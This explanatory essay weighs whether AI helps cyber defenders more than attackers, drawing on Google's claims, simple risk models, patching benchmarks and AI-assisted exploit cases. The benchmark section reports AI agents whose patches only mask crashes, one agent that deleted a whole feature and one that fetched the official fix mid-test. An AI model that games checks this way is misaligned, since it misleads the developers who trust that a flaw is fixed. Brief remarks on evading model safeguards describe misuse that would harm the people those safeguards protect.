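Shane Huntley thinks AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers, even though both sides have it. His claim does not depend on how well Google polices Gemini. Huntley cofounded Google's Threat Analysis Group, and according to CYBERSEC he has led teams against government-backed hackers and other serious threats for 16 years. In the earlier talk that Nikkei Asia summarized, he gave three reasons for optimism. First, Google and other technology companies hold vast amounts of security data that AI can use. Second, AI is an "equalizer" because it can give organizations with weak security abilities that only the best-protected ones used to have. Third, automated defenses built into widely used platforms can respond at any hour, even for an organization without a security officer.

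He added that defenders had to stay vigilant because attackers were using AI too. By May 2026 he sounded more worried. Fortune India's *“AI is industrialising cybercrime”, says Google Threat Intelligence CTO* reported his warning of an arms race. The Mainstream's *AI-driven cyberattacks are becoming faster and harder to detect* quoted him as saying, "We don't have days to patch anymore." He expected defenders to lose if they worked at human speed against attackers working at computer speed.

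Huntley can be optimistic about what defenders can do with AI and still warn about what happens if they are slow to do it. Royal Hansen, the Google vice president in charge of cybersecurity, says in CTech's *The only way to win cyberwarfare is to let defenders fix vulnerabilities* that defenders have to fix flaws as fast as attackers exploit them. A good argument for Huntley's claim therefore has to show both that AI offers defenders more than it offers attackers and that defenders will use it in time.

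### The defender's dilemma

Google makes its case most fully in *Secure, Empower, Advance*, a paper from February 2024. The paper starts from the imbalance Huntley described in his talk, known as the defender's dilemma, in which an attacker needs only one gap.

Google traces the dilemma to three causes. First, the internet's designers wanted it to deliver information reliably and paid little attention to checking who was sending it. Second, software has become more complex as developers add new layers on top of old ones, creating flaws where the layers meet. Third, attackers can concentrate their efforts. Millions of organizations have something worth stealing, and most have no IT staff. A large company has specialists, but they must sort through alerts from the whole network, while an attacker can pick one target and wait for a mistake. An attacker who finds a flaw in common software can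 also keep it secret, sometimes for years.

Google believes AI can help with all of this by managing complexity, giving small organizations expert help and finding hidden flaws before attackers do. But it concedes that success is "by no means assured" and that attackers' use of AI could lead to another arms race that prolongs the dilemma. The paper is also partly a policy argument. Google warns governments against rules that would limit AI in critical infrastructure, arguing that they would restrict defenders but not attackers.

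### The dilemma as a formula

Suppose an organization has n entry points, such as servers, employee accounts and connected devices. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, then each holds with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker gets in if at least one fails:

chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives some results for invented values.

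| Entry points | Chance that each fails | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

If an organization has 100 entry points and each withstands attack 99 percent of the time, it will still probably suffer a breach. To bring that risk below 5 percent, it would need to cut each entry point's chance of failure to about one in 2,000. People find this hard because they get tired and overlook things. AI could check all 100 entry points every day with the same care, which is the best reason to think it favors defenders.

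The last row of the table shows how an organization could lose that gain. If AI makes each entry point ten times safer but the organization connects ten times as many systems, its risk stays about the same. Google expects AI to add to complexity unless someone intervenes, because it helps developers create more software. The value of p also depends on the attacker, so better attack tools that double it would cancel out better defenses that halve it.

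The formula leaves out some things that help defenders. One is that entry points often run the same software, so they tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where either all 100 fail or none do, the chance of a breach is only 1 percent. Shared software helps society less than it helps a single organization, since a flaw in it would expose every organization that uses it.

A breach is also only the start of an attack. If an intruder needs five more steps to steal the data, and the defender has a 50 percent chance of catching the intruder at each one, the intruder gets through all five only about 3 percent of the time. The dilemma is reversed at this stage, because the defender needs to catch the intruder only once.

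The security writer Bruce Schneier makes a similar point in Rosenblatt's *How AI can boost defenders* (2026), an edited transcript of a Google podcast. He describes an attack as a chain of seven steps and thinks AI can improve the defense at each one. But detection helps only if the defender reacts before the theft is complete, and an intruder who fails can often try again. If each of 50 independent attempts has a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 percent. The defender can lower those odds by learning from the failed attempts.

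### What defenders know

Huntley's first reason, that defenders have more data, also convinced Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud. In Witts's *Google Cloud's Anton Chuvakin* (2026), Chuvakin says he was skeptical at first when Phil Venables, Google Cloud's former head of information security, argued that AI would favor defenders in the long term. He now agrees, and calls the view "somewhat unpopular" at a time when people can already use a language model to hack.

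Email filtering shows how much defenders can gain from data. Nikkei Asia reports that Gmail blocks 99.9 percent of spam and phishing messages before they reach the inbox. A company that sees billions of messages can recognize a new fraud after the first few copies and protect its other users. The Mainstream reports that phishing fell from nearly 22 percent of intrusions to about 6 percent within a few years and credits better detection.

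But a falling share doesn't necessarily mean less phishing. If phishing caused 22 of 100 intrusions one year and 24 of 400 in a later year, its share would fall from 22 to 6 percent even though the number of cases rose. Attackers had also moved to other methods. In the Asia-Pacific region, 33 percent of the incidents that Google's Mandiant handled involved exploits and 11 percent involved voice phishing, in which the attacker phones the victim. When defenders block one method, attackers can look for another, as the dilemma predicts.

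Some of Google's figures also sound more general than they are. According to Nikkei Asia's summary, AI improved malware detection by 70 percent. The figure probably comes from VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. In the 2024 paper, Google says VirusTotal's AI was *up to* 70 percent better than traditional methods at detecting malicious scripts, which are only one kind of malware.

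A more serious objection is that attackers may not need much data. The Russian-linked group that Anthropic caught had AI agents rewrite its malware until security products no longer detected it. The agents only needed to know whether each product detected the latest version, so the defenders' years of accumulated data gave little protection in that case.

Francis deSouza (2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer, emphasizes a different kind of knowledge in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage*. He argues that a company knows where its systems are, how its programs normally behave and which team is responsible for each, while an outsider has to discover all this by probing. If a scan turns up an old test server, the attacker cannot tell whether it leads to the customer database, but the company can look this up and decide whether to fix the server today or next month.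 Post Today's *แก้เกมภัยไซเบอร์ Google ชี้แนวทางใช้ AI ชิงความได้เปรียบแฮกเกอร์* (2026) shows that Google was still making this argument in late November.

The argument is sound for a company that knows its own network, but many companies do not. Google wrote in 2024 that breaches happen every year through devices the network's operator did not realize were connected. deSouza acknowledges that companies used to have this information scattered across separate tools, and says AI can now bring it together. If so, the combined information would also be extremely useful to an intruder who obtained it. An intruder's own AI could also map the network much faster than a person could, which would shorten the time during which the defender knows more.

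The only result deSouza gives is for the bank Morgan Stanley, which he says cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9 percent, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a cut of about 97 percent, and a 99.9 percent cut would leave less than three seconds, so the two figures may measure different things. Morgan Stanley is also a Google customer with far more money and staff than the organizations Huntley expects AI to help most.

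### Help for organizations without experts

Huntley's second reason concerns those organizations. A construction company with 20 employees cannot hire a security specialist, but an AI system might check its settings, install its updates and explain its alerts. Google cites early studies in which inexperienced workers gained the most from AI. It argues that defenders have more to gain than attackers because many defenders have no security skills, while every attacker already has some.

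This reasoning counts only existing attackers. If AI helps beginners most, it should also help people who wanted to commit cybercrime but couldn't before. In SiliconANGLE's *AI vs. AI* (2026), deSouza himself warns that attackers no longer need deep technical expertise to launch sophisticated attacks. Google's 2024 paper also predicts that AI will help attackers with limited resources.

The number of breaches depends on how many attacks there are and what share of them succeed. Suppose criminals attack 200 small companies a year and succeed half the time, causing 100 breaches. If AI protection cuts the success rate to 20 percent and the number of attacks stays the same, there will be 40 breaches. If easier tools also raise the number of attacks to 1,000, there will be 200 breaches, twice the original number, even though each attack is less likely to succeed.

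The protection also has to reach companies that never ask for it. Huntley proposes building it into platforms that people already use. Google compares this to cloud computing, where the provider installs the patches and customers don't need to know about them. This should work well for a company that keeps its email and files with a large provider, but it does much less for one that relies on its own old server.

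### Defense at machine speed

Huntley's third reason is automated defense, which matters because attacks are getting faster. deSouza says the handoff between the first and second stages of an attack used to take eight hours and now takes 22 seconds. He links the change to AI agents but offers no evidence that they caused it, and an ordinary program can also pass on a stolen password in seconds.

Hultquist expects criminals to gain more from AI than spies do, partly because criminals need to move fast. In Fortune (2026), he describes them as racing to take data or lock a victim's files for ransom (ransomware) before anyone stops them, and he expects AI to be "a huge advantage" for them.

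Schneier nevertheless bets on the defenders in the long term. He argues that attackers already work at computer speed and that defenders will eventually match them, so defenders have more room to improve. But improving at the same rate as the attackers would not be enough. Suppose a thief needs 60 minutes to steal a company's data and the company needs 600 minutes to notice and respond. If AI makes both ten times faster, the thief needs 6 minutes and the company needs 60, so the thief still finishes first. To stop the theft in time, the company would have to speed up by more than ten times as much as the thief.

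Human approval is often the slowest part of the company's response. Chuvakin used to recommend that a human check every critical decision. He changed his mind after building a small program for his podcast. The program was right 85 percent of the time and badly wrong the rest, and checking its results tired him out within about a day. He now thinks human review suits rare, critical tasks for which an expert is available.

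Removing the human makes the defender's mistakes more harmful. If a hospital's security system disconnected 100 computers a week and was wrong as often as Chuvakin's program, it would cut off 15 healthy ones, perhaps including one a surgeon was using. An attacker whose agents fail 15 percent of the time loses only 15 percent of the potential victims. Attackers can therefore hand their work over to AI earlier than defenders can, and the defenders' systems have to be much more accurate before anyone will let them act alone.

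### When both sides find more flaws

Schneier also argues that AI will favor defenders in the long run. Attackers and defenders can both use it to find software flaws, but once a defender fixes a flaw, it is gone forever. He expects developers eventually to build AI flaw-finders into their programming tools, so that most flaws would never reach the public. In the short term, he thinks attackers benefit more, because much old code is vulnerable and they have no bureaucracy or purchasing rules to slow them down.

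A simple model shows how attackers could gain first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability q, independently of the other. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. The expected number of such flaws is 100 × q × (1 − q).

When both sides find 10 percent of 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 that the defender has missed. When both find 50 percent, the attacker has 25. At 90 percent the number is back to 9, and at 99 percent it is 1. Better tools help the attacker at first, because the defender still misses most of the flaws. Past 50 percent they help the defender, but the defender is no better off than at 10 percent until both sides find more than 90 percent.

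Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described the same pattern in their 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* In simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, they found that growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. In this view, AI could change the balance just by letting both sides do much more of what they already do, even if it brought no new kind of attack.

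Even when the defender reaches 99 percent, the attacker has at least one usable flaw about 63 percent of the time, for the same reason that a breach is probable across 100 fairly safe entry points. At 99.9 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

The model also makes several assumptions, including that both sides have equally good tools. If the defender finds 90 percent of the flaws and the attacker 50 percent, the attacker has 5 usable flaws. If their abilities are reversed, the attacker has 45. Defenders can therefore avoid the early period of danger if they get better tools first, which is a reason to give them early access to new AI models.

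The argument also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. An attacker could try to avoid this overlap by searching programs that defenders seldom check, such as old or obscure ones.

The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws. If AI helps programmers write so much software that the number grows to 1,000, the attacker has about 10 usable flaws even when both sides find 99 percent. That is slightly more than at the beginning. Schneier's proposal to search code before its release would help by keeping new flaws out of released software.

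Schneier is also too optimistic in saying that repaired vulnerabilities are "gone forever." Google reported that over 40 percent of the zero-days it discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. A developer who fixes one faulty line may leave the same mistake elsewhere in the program, and the published fix can show attackers what to look for.

The most important assumption is that defenders immediately repair the flaws they find. If they repair only a share r of those flaws before attackers can use them, the attacker has 100 × q × (1 − q × r) usable flaws.

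| Share of flaws each side finds | All repaired in time | 90% repaired in time | 50% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

A defender who finds every flaw still ends up worse off if the repairs are too slow. If defenders repair half of the flaws in time, better tools never help them, and the attacker ends up with about five times as many usable flaws as at the start. Defenders who repair 90 percent still finish slightly worse off, and they have to repair more than about 91 percent to finish better off.

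This model is crude, but it points to the argument's weakness. In Matthews's *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026), Hultquist says that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Defenders found those flaws first, but the attacks still succeed because the fix has not reached the computer that the attacker chooses.

### Who pays for faster repair

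Technology alone may not solve this, because speed costs money. The Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) asked Schneier whether defenders have a chance if exploiting a flaw is always cheaper than patching it. He replied that this is more an economic problem than a security one. Companies neglect security because other people bear much of the cost of a breach. Suppose a breach would cost a company $1 million and its customers $9 million, and preventing it would cost $3 million. Prevention would save $7 million overall but leave the company $2 million worse off. The company would pay for prevention if AI lowered the price to $500,000, but at $1.5 million it would still do nothing unless the law or its customers made it bear more of the damage.

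Schneier also expects conflict between companies and their software suppliers. If a company wants its AI to change a purchased program every other day, the supplier will object because it can hardly support a different version for every customer. He thinks the industry will have to rethink how it sells software and what it means to own it. Such changes can take much longer than developing a better model.

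Schneier expects an arms race lasting several years. When the podcast appeared in December 2025, he had not yet seen good defensive AI tools, so his bet rested on what he expected defenders to build. Galina Antova, who runs the security startup Kai, is more optimistic. In Alspach's *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months* (2026), she agrees that attackers are ahead but says defenders will probably gain a permanent advantage within 12 to 18 months, provided that organizations invest in faster defenses, which her company sells. Her forecast can be tested because its deadline falls roughly between November 2027 and May 2028, while Huntley's "long run" has no deadline. One bad year for defenders would not refute his claim, but it would become much less plausible if AI kept finding flaws faster and repairs did not speed up.

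## How defenders use AI to find and repair flaws first

Google and other companies now run the kind of AI tools Schneier was waiting for, which look for software flaws and write repairs. Much of this work is on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Each project has maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept.

### From a suspicion to a patch

Defenders first choose which code to search, because thorough scans with the best models are slow and expensive. Chris Betz, Google Cloud's chief information security officer, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google starts with code that outsiders can reach and that would do the most damage if it failed.

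Royal Hansen told CTech that the model then searches for flaws by following how data moves through a program, feeding unexpected input into the places where the program receives data, and recording what happens. An older method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one crashes it.

AI models often report flaws that don't exist. A later edition of *Cloud CISO Perspectives* says that under 7 percent of the flaws reported by simple AI scanners are real. Google's system therefore tries to trigger each suspected flaw. An agent writes a proof of concept, which is an input or short program that sets off the flaw, and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. This works best for memory errors, which usually crash the program. If a website shows one customer another customer's bills, nothing crashes, so the agent needs another way to recognize the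 failure.

Once the flaw is confirmed, one agent traces the failure through the code and another writes a patch. A third agent rebuilds the program, checks that the proof of concept no longer works, and runs the program's existing tests. Only patches that pass go to a human reviewer.

If the code belongs to an outside project, its maintainers then decide whether to accept the patch. In July 2026 Google connected its repair agent, CodeMender, to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) say in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and that its engineers review every patch before a maintainer receives it. They call this review a temporary measure for the test phase.

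Google's 2026 descriptions of CodeMender, the OSS-Fuzz service and its internal pipeline all include a human reviewer, although Hansen has said, "I don't need a person for every security patch." *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) puts a careful review at 16 minutes per patch. At that rate, 1,000 patches would take one person almost seven working weeks.

Checking the findings takes work too. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 became a report, though some of the others may have been duplicates.

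### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Google DeepMind built the AI agent Big Sleep with Project Zero, a Google team of expert hackers who look for flaws in widely used software. The agent found its first real flaw in October 2024, in the database program SQLite. According to Google Project Zero (2024), SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report.

By August 2025 Google had announced 20 more flaws found by Big Sleep. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* lists the video software FFmpeg and the image software ImageMagick among the affected programs. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* that Big Sleep found and reproduced the flaws by itself, and people then verified them. Google's larger figures from 2026 are for other systems, so they do not show how much Big Sleep has improved.

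Big Sleep's best-known discovery is a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Walker (2025) says in *A summer of security* that only threat actors knew of this flaw and that Google used information from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) to predict they were about to use it. Big Sleep found the flaw, and Google reported it for patching before the attackers could exploit it. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

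The case matters because defenders removed a flaw that attackers already knew about, and secret flaws are among an attacker's greatest advantages. Most flaws that defenders fix are ones attackers might never have found. The case also suggests that defenders may not need to find nearly every flaw in a program if threat intelligence helps them find the few that attackers are preparing to use.

But Big Sleep had intelligence to work from, and neither Walker nor Sandra Joyce, the head of Google Threat Intelligence, says how precise it was. A clue that named SQLite would have narrowed the search to one program. Joyce wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that without Big Sleep, a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. This suggests that Google knew roughly where to look, and that Big Sleep's main contribution was speed.

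A skilled person might have found the flaw in time too. Google could test this by giving the same clue to several experts and timing them, but it has not reported such a test. The case also depended on attackers leaving a clue. If a group prepares its exploit unnoticed, Big Sleep has to find the flaw without one.

### What Google's numbers measure

Google's other systems cover more code than this one case, but its figures for them count different things.

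| System | Reported result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 20 flaws announced by August 2025 | Discoveries that people verified |
| CodeMender | 72 fixes by October 2025 | Patches added to open-source projects |
| AI tools for Chrome | 1,072 security bugs by July 2026 | Unclear whether AI found or fixed them all |
| Code-scanning agents | Hundreds of flaws a month by September 2026 | Flaws stopped before the code went into use |
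| AI Threat Defense | None in the launch announcement | Google gives only goals |

The CodeMender figure of 72 accepted patches is the most informative about repair, because people outside Google accepted them. It is also old, and Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, still gave the same number in July 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) said that projects had accepted "many" of the patches it submitted, but did not give an acceptance rate. Having 72 patches accepted out of 80 would be excellent, but 72 out of 500 would mean that maintainers had spent most of their review time on patches they did not use.

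The most striking result for Chrome is a bug that Google used Gemini to find in early 2026, which could have let an attacker who had taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says the bug had survived for more than 13 years, so years of fuzzing and expert review had missed it. The reported total of 1,072 Chrome security bugs is harder to interpret, because the headline of Shah (2026), *Google says AI fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome*, credits AI with the repairs, but the article's summary says that AI identified the bugs.

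The code-scanning agents work earlier, before a flaw reaches anyone. Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) say in *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* that the agents check every change to the hundreds of millions of lines of code that run Google's infrastructure. This is close to what Schneier hoped developers would do. However, Google's engineers might have caught some of these flaws in ordinary review, and the figure does not show how many serious flaws the agents missed.

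Google sells these methods to other companies through AI Threat Defense, which it launched in May 2026. The product combines CodeMender, Gemini and other AI models with Mandiant's expertise and software from Wiz, Google's cloud security business. Customers first reduce what outsiders can reach, then scan for flaws, rank them by risk, repair them and watch for attacks. Wiz helps rank the flaws by showing which programs are exposed to the internet and what data they can reach.

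deSouza (2026), in *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary*, gives the goal of cutting repair time "from weeks to minutes" but reports no customer who has done so. Google's evidence for CodeMender as a product consists mainly of praise from customers. In Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, the head of security operations at the trading company Robinhood says that CodeMender consistently found critical flaws that other AI tools missed. That may be true, but he does not say how many flaws it found or which tools he compared.

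*Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November Google also added controls on what these agents may do. An agent that can change a company's code could do considerable damage if it made a mistake or an attacker took control of it.

### How well AI finds and repairs flaws in tests

*CyberGym-E2E*, by independent researchers Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), tests how well AI agents find and repair flaws, using 920 real memory errors from 139 open-source projects. In the easier test, an agent receives a flaw's proof of concept and crash report and only has to write a patch. In the harder one, it receives just the code and has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The patch has to stop the crash and pass the project developers' tests. Each attempt had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row of the table.

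| Model | Repairs a flaw it is shown | Finds and repairs any flaw | Finds and repairs the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The researchers conclude that finding flaws is harder for AI than repairing them. But discovery is improving quickly. On an earlier set of 615 of these flaws, the best model under the same limits completed the whole job only 22.6 percent of the time.

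The last two columns differ because agents often found a flaw other than the one the researchers had in mind. Finding other flaws is still useful, but it would not have helped in the SQLite case, where Google needed to find one particular flaw. The last column is the closest measurement of q, which is the chance of finding a given flaw in the simple model of the race between attackers and defenders. If q is 22 percent, the attacker in that model has about 17 usable flaws in 100, and better tools on both sides would at first raise that number. A real defender can search the same code many times and with newer AI models, so the true chance is probably higher.

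The high repair scores are less reassuring than they look, because a patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying flaw. A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how. A compiler first translates a Ruby program, and a second component then runs the translation. When a command has many arguments (the values it works on), the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list, but it sometimes failed to because of a wrong number in the code. The second component then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have.

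The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed. This check stopped the original proof of concept, but similar commands could still cause the same error, and some harmless programs could silently produce wrong results.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *PatchBench* to explain why they built a stricter test. They selected 213 repair tasks in which, as in mruby, the cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They also altered the surrounding code so that agents could not simply reproduce a published fix from memory. They then generated related inputs that triggered the same flaw, to check whether a patch stopped those too, and harmless inputs, to check whether the program still gave the right results.

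| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Passes all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks. Increasing the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task raised the best agent's score only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. The most common failure was adding a narrow check near the crash, like the one in mruby. One agent prevented a crash by deleting a whole feature.

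Gemini 3.5 Flash is also CodeMender's default model, but its score here doesn't measure how well CodeMender performs, because CodeMender has its own tools and checks. Shen and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult flaws, so agents probably do better on ordinary ones.

A study with a broader selection of bugs found a similar gap. Researchers at Northwestern University tested AI patches for 112 security bugs from 84 projects, using the tests that maintainers had written for the real fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61 percent of the time. The researchers' paper, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), adds that models had improved much faster at stopping crashes than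 at writing patches that did what the developers intended.

Some agents found existing fixes during the tests. One agent with web access downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. A human programmer might do the same, but this wouldn't work for a new flaw, which has no published fix. Telling the model how to build and test the program also raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

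The Northwestern researchers call a patch that only hides a flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because developers then believe the problem is solved. This slightly overstates the harm, since such a patch does stop an attacker who has only the original proof of concept. But a more capable attacker can also learn from the patch where to look.

The worst results for AI patches come from the password company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious flaws that had become public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no mistaken change to the program's behavior. Few patches met this standard. The researchers had expected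 failures or new flaws in more than 30 percent of cases, and the results were worse. Bressers (2026) puts the failure rate at about half in the title of his interview with Hoodlet, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

Six flaws are too few to give a general failure rate, and the researchers picked them partly because they were complicated to repair. The two models also graded most of the patches, and people reviewed the cases where they disagreed, so a mistake that both models missed could have passed. The models tested are no longer the newest, and current ones probably do better. Still, all these results support keeping a human reviewer, because stopping a crash does not prove that the flaw is gone.

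### Giving defenders stronger models first

The 1Password researchers used versions of the models with safeguards meant for verified security professionals. AI companies increasingly base access on who the user is. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos to selected organizations. In November it took a different approach, announcing two versions of the same underlying model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Google restricts Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version tuned for finding and repairing flaws, to governments and trusted partners.

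Early access gives defenders a head start. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that Athena, a system from the security company Chainguard, confirmed over a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run with Mythos. Most would have let an attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. This is Chainguard's account of its own product, and it does not show how much Mythos contributed. Chainguard would have to run Athena on the same code with a publicly available model to find out.

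The model may matter less than one would expect from the restrictions. Betz says a weaker model can beat the best one if it has an expert who knows the code and a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools and checks its work. Vetted security companies are more likely than volunteer maintainers to have both, but so are well-funded hacking groups.

The value of a head start also depends on how many flaws defenders repair during it. Suppose a new model can find 300 flaws in a program, and defenders get it six months before attackers have anything comparable. If the maintainers can review and release 30 patches a month, 120 flaws will still be open after six months. At 60 patches a month, they will fix all 300 a month before the attackers catch up.

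Leaks could shorten this period. Criminals already steal and resell access to AI models, and each newly vetted organization is another place to steal access from. Anthropic could cut off a stolen account once it noticed the theft, but it couldn't cut off a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model, anyone who got around Fable's safeguards would also gain much of what the vetting is meant to protect.

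Rival companies can also end defenders' head start. On PatchBench, the best agents using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were less than three percentage points apart. If their models are just as close in their ability to find flaws, one company's restrictions will delay attackers only until another company releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. Makers of open-weight models cannot vet the people who download them.

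Vetting also tends to exclude volunteer maintainers and other defenders without the backing of an established company. Anthropic partly addresses this with a free scanner for open-source projects. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, explains that Anthropic runs Mythos and other Claude models on the code and sends the maintainers reports with proposed fixes. Maintainers and everyone who installs the repaired program thus benefit from the stronger model without needing access to it.

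Maintainers still have to review the fixes that AI proposes. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes funding to help them turn large numbers of AI findings into fixes that people use. The Record reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740 a month. A maintainer with a few free hours a week could take months to release a patch, even when the report is correct and the patch is sound.

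## Whether patches can outrun AI-assisted attacks

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it, and publishing it gives attackers a strong hint about the flaw. AI may help attackers use that hint faster without helping defenders install patches sooner. In that case, finding more flaws could leave many organizations less safe.

### What a patch tells attackers

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes a patch and publishes it with a short description of the problem. Customers then have to install the patch before attackers work out how to use the flaw. Sometimes attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is publicly available. GTIG defines such a flaw as a zero-day, and even the fastest patching can't protect its first victims.

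Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after it. For example, a new version of a file-sharing program might reject any file name containing "../", which tells a computer to go up one folder. An attacker can infer that the old version let users reach files outside their own folder, and can try such a name on every server still running it. The maker can hardly avoid revealing this, because the repair has to change the faulty code. Anyone can read the change in open-source software, but with other software attackers have to compare the finished programs, which are harder to read.

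Using a patch to find the flaw it fixes takes much less work than finding a new flaw. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, both sides had to search all the code, but an attacker with a patch only has to study the lines that changed.

AI can now compare patched and unpatched code without help. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes how exploit_agent, the system for turning patches into exploits that GTIG reported in November, continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. GTIG believes attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because patched flaws give the AI a limited amount of material to study.

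Riley doesn't say how long exploit_agent took to turn a patch into an exploit, but another case shows how short that time can be. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, before the flaws were public. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers and the company Huntress had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations and probably also used AI-written exploits. At one organization, the intruder gained administrative control of the whole network within minutes.

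The case shows that an organization that installs updates once a month could be far too late. How much time AI saved is unclear, because nobody knows how long skilled people would have needed to write the same exploits.

### An exploit for an unknown flaw

Attackers also seem to have used AI to find a flaw that had no patch. The criminals whose planned mass attack GTIG helped disrupt in May had a script that got around two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. The script worked on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser.

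Google Threat Intelligence Group believes a model helped, in part because the script contained many explanatory notes, detailed help menus and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code.

The type of flaw is some further evidence that a language model found it. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login rules that trusted something it should have checked. Using such an exception doesn't crash anything, so fuzzing would probably miss it. GTIG says the best language models are good at noticing that an exception contradicts what the developer was trying to do. A careful human reader could notice it too, so this doesn't settle whether a model or a person found the flaw.

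To use the exploit, the criminals would also have had to obtain a valid username and password. *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Google also alerted law enforcement.

In June, Sandra Joyce told a US House subcommittee that this was the only confirmed case GTIG had seen of an attacker developing a zero-day exploit with AI. She expected that attackers were already using other such exploits, partly because governments had probably done significant research in this area (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). That is plausible, but one confirmed case is not enough to establish how often attackers find new flaws before defenders do.

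### Where the figure of 1.6 days comes from

Google has also cited a statistic that the time to first exploitation fell from 1.3 years in 2020 to 1.6 days in 2026. The numbers match those of Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit newly published flaws. Its average for 2020 is 487 days, or 1.3 years, and Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, quotes the site's figure of 1.6 days in March 2026.

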